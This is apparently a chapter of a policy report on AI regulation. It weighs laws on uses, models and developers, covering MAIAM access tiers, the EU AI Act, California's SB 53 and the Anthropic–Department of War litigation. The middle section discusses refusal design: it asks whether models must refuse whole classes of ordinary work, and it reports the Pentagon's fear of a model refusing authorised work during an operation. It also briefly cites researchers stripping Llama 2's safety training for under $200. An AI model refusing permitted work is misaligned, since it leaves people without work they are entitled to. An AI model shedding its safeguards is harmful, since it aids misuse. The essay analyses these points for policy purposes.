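Developers wrote most of the restrictions described so far, and each can change its own rules. A law could bind even developers that would rather have no rules. Lawmakers have to decide whether such a law should apply to what people do with AI, to the models, or to the companies that build them.

### The case for regulating uses

A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a harmful web page, which the model has no access to. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude in *AI safety is not a model property* that the only way to ensure a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write any emails. They make the same argument about biology. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Anthropic came close to imposing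 this restriction when it launched Fable 5.

They want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They make exceptions for a few outputs, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

Their essay is mainly about where to put safeguards, but it also supports laws against misuse. Fraud and hacking are already crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and legislators can add new offences where they find gaps. Unlike a limit on a model, a law against misuse doesn't restrict honest users.

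Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, add a practical reason. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to misuse instead of relying on keeping models out of the wrong hands. They don't propose a law on uses or play down the technology, which they call transformative. But if they are right about availability, any law that withholds models will work only temporarily.

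The main weakness of use-based law is that it punishes people after the harm is done. A court can make a fraudster repay the money, but it can't reverse an epidemic, and hackers working for a foreign government have little to fear from a US prosecutor. The evidence has also changed. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor rightly compared models with the tools attackers already had, and reported that openly available models added little risk in finding software flaws. Since then, Mythos Preview has found and exploited unknown flaws in major browsers without human help.

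Use-based laws can also burden honest people heavily. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Millions of businesses use models from a handful of leading developers, so a rule on uses can require far more paperwork in total than a rule on models.

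### The case for regulating models

The argument for regulating models is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count monitoring as an advantage of closed models, and nobody can monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

People can change a model after it is published, so testing it beforehand doesn't solve the problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200. A regulator could approve a model that refuses to discuss weapons and, a week later, find an altered version online that discusses them. If the possible harm is irreversible, the law has to apply before publication.

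*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. This is hard to dispute, but legislators still have to work out which models need a rule.

It is difficult to write a law that targets models by what they can do. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI released o1-mini at about the same time. This small model beat many leading ones at mathematics and programming, but it was almost certainly below the threshold. Models of this kind also do better when they get more time to work on an answer, and a count of training operations doesn't measure that improvement.

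Which operations count toward the threshold is open to argument. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to have an older model write some of the training text. The total is above 10^26 only if the law counts both. Failed training runs raise the same question. If two states answer it differently, the same model could be regulated in only one of them.

A law could avoid such proxies by applying to any model found to have dangerous abilities. But then a developer could avoid being covered by not looking for those abilities, and the public currently depends on developers to look for them.

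Risk can also come from a combination of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a very capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such information. Each might pass a test alone, but someone with access to both could use the agent to act on the weaker model's information.

### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead. Ball is the former White House adviser who later criticised the June ban on foreign users, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

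Supporters of regulating developers compare AI companies to banks. Regulators approve medicines one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because its products change constantly and a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. An AI company can likewise change a model's safeguards at any time. It can also create risks unrelated to any particular model, for example by failing to check employees who could sabotage its security.

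Their paper doesn't directly discuss decisions about access, but its proposal would affect them. A law triggered only by new models might not have covered Anthropic's decision to open Mythos to more applicants in October 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company might have to disclose any major decision likely to add a substantial risk of severe harm, whatever the company calls it. Admitting a new group of users, switching off a classifier or publishing weights could all qualify. A regulator could then check whether the company vets people as it claims to.

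The proposal leaves open who should get access. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection nuclear power stations face, but don't choose among them.

The most serious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend far less than $1 billion. MegaSyn, for example, needed only a few hours of computing to list 40,000 toxins. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They do think society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure if that happens. The problem is more pressing now than when they wrote in 2025, because open-weight models are perhaps only months behind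 the leading ones.

They worry less that a company would split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are so few leading developers that the trick would be obvious.

### Tiers that rise with capability

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would regulate who may use a model, with conditions that become stricter as the model becomes more capable. Every system gets a tier from 1 (open to all) to 3 (vetted organisations only):

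tier = the highest of (capability tier, autonomy tier, domain tier, usage and safety tier)

The capability tier depends mainly on tests for dangerous abilities. The autonomy tier rises if a system can act for long periods or acquire resources by itself. The domain tier covers fields where mistakes have serious consequences, such as aviation. The last tier depends on the system's declared purpose and how robust its safeguards are.

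Because the highest tier applies, a harmless purpose can never lower the result. A homework tutor built on a leading model might be tier 1 by purpose but tier 3 by capability, so it would be placed in tier 3 and schoolchildren couldn't use it. Applied strictly, the rule would also have kept the public from using Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5. A regulator could avoid that by rating the model together with its filters, but then the tier would depend on how well the filters worked, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

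The proposal would improve on the current arrangement by having independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, assign tiers using published criteria. A company would no longer decide alone which of its competing customers gets a model first. The proposal acknowledges that restricting the best models concentrates power, that weights leak and that some developers will release their models anyway. It doesn't describe how a rejected applicant could appeal.

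### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act combines rules on uses with rules on models. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It classes others, including hiring and credit scoring, as "high-risk" and attaches duties such as risk management and human oversight. A bank would have these duties if it used a model to score loan applicants, but not if it used the same model to summarise meetings. The bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has been revising their timetable in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

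Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold because of their abilities or number of users. These exceptions partly address Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to compute thresholds. The Act's preamble also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which settles one of their questions about what to count.

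The EU AI Act gives the European Commission power to restrict access to a model. According to RUSI, the Commission's AI Office can first demand information under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92, with help from independent experts. The Commission can then ask the developer under Article 93 to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

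Article 93 lets the Commission withdraw a model from the European market, but withdrawing an open-weight model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The Commission also can't make a US company supply a model, so Article 93 would not have helped European customers who lost Fable 5 in June.

### What California's law allows

California replaced the vetoed bill with a milder one, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It sets thresholds for both models and developers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties apply to developers of such models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1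 billion of damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a report with each new frontier model that includes any general restrictions on its use.

SB 53 gives no state official the power to block a release or decide who may use a model. But the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, so a company that promises in its framework to keep a dangerous ability from the public can face a penalty for releasing it. Because each company writes its own framework, a careful company takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. A company may also revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

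Both triggers leave gaps. A start-up that spends $2 billion a year on research but sells nothing would escape the heaviest duties, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. If so, the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model may not have applied to them. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high and should cover more of them.

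| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Bans some and attaches duties to others | No bans, but developers must publish their own restrictions |
| Models | Duties above 10^25 training operations, or if the Commission designates the model | Reports on models above 10^26 training operations |
| Developers | No size test for the main duties | Heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue |
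| Power to restrict access to a model | Yes, held by the Commission | None |

In the United States, the power to cut off access has come from export law, which officials used in June without a public hearing.

### May a developer forbid a lawful use?

The EU and California rules limit what developers and users may do. The opposite problem arises when a developer is stricter than the law, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

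Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but kept two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court record of what followed. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

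According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth also told every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, which reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). She called the government's supporting record "slim". Her order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

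On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the US Department of War in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns a 2018 law that lets the department exclude risky products from its supply chain. In a case summary of the same title, Krumins and Ligon (2026) report the majority's view that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

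Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

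Neither ruling requires Anthropic to allow the two uses. Companies often forbid lawful uses. OpenAI, for example, bans political campaigning with its products, although campaigning is legal. A customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The courts disagree about what the government may do to a company that refuses.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes the best case against Anthropic. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't embed its product in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because elected officials, not companies, answer for decisions about war.

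This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, or to insist on its terms before it depends on a product, but it doesn't justify punishing contractors for using Claude in unrelated work. The argument also depends on the law already setting suitable limits. If Americans want to restrict military surveillance or autonomous weapons, Congress can pass limits that bind every supplier. The EU's AI Act wouldn't set such limits, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

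The appeals court's reasoning also depends on whether a developer enforces a ban by contract or through the model's design. A contractual ban leaves the model able to do the forbidden work. Huamani reports that the majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would change Claude's design so that it could not do work the department considered authorised. A commander can plan around a contract's terms, but not around a model's unexpected refusal during an operation. A developer that sells to governments could reduce this fear by promising to give notice before it changes what its model will refuse.

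Ordinary customers have less bargaining power than the Pentagon. If the three or four best suppliers all forbid a lawful use, they restrict a small laboratory much as a law would, but without a legislature's approval.

### Published rules and a right to appeal

RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, by what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they end up on the wrong side. Each legal approach requires different answers:

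| What the law targets | What it must publish | Who needs an appeal | Main privacy cost | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Which uses are banned or need safeguards | People and businesses accused of a banned use | Somebody has to record or inspect what users do | Mainly the user |
| Models | The threshold and how to measure it | The developer | Small for users, unless the law also requires monitoring | The developer |
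| Large developers | The size test and the duties | The developer | Small for users, larger for staff who must pass checks | The company and its managers |
| Access by tier | The tests for each tier and the evidence applicants need | Developers and rejected users | Large, because users must prove who they are and accept records of their work | The user and whoever approved them |

Current law mostly protects developers. Before the Commission fines a developer under the AI Act, it must let the developer respond, and EU judges can review the fine. In the United States, Judge Lin held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to a fair process before the government acted against it. The Constitution restrains the government but not a private company choosing its customers, so a hospital that Anthropic rejects for one of its access tiers can't make the same argument. The hospital might have a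 claim if the government had made the decision.

European data protection law gives people some rights to contest fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Closing a researcher's account might qualify, but blocking a single question probably wouldn't.

A law that required vetted access could give applicants the missing protections: a written reason, a deadline for the decision and a review by somebody outside the original team. This would take some of developers' staff time, but banks and licensing boards manage similar procedures. RUSI recommends agreeing minimum disclosure rules first and formal standards later, because standards bodies work slowly. It also wants access to follow established security principles, such as collecting no more data than necessary and setting an end date.

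Legislators also have to decide who pays when safeguards fail. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the *least cost avoider* principle, which puts responsibility on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If a model's host could stop a $10 million fraud with a $100,000 filter, while banks would have to spend $2 million, the host should be liable. If the fraud used an ordinary email that no filter could recognise, it may be better to hold the banks liable.

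They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The reports could include how many accounts a host closed, how many it reopened and how much misuse it found in a sample of requests its filters let through. Regulators could then compare hosts without reading their customers' conversations.
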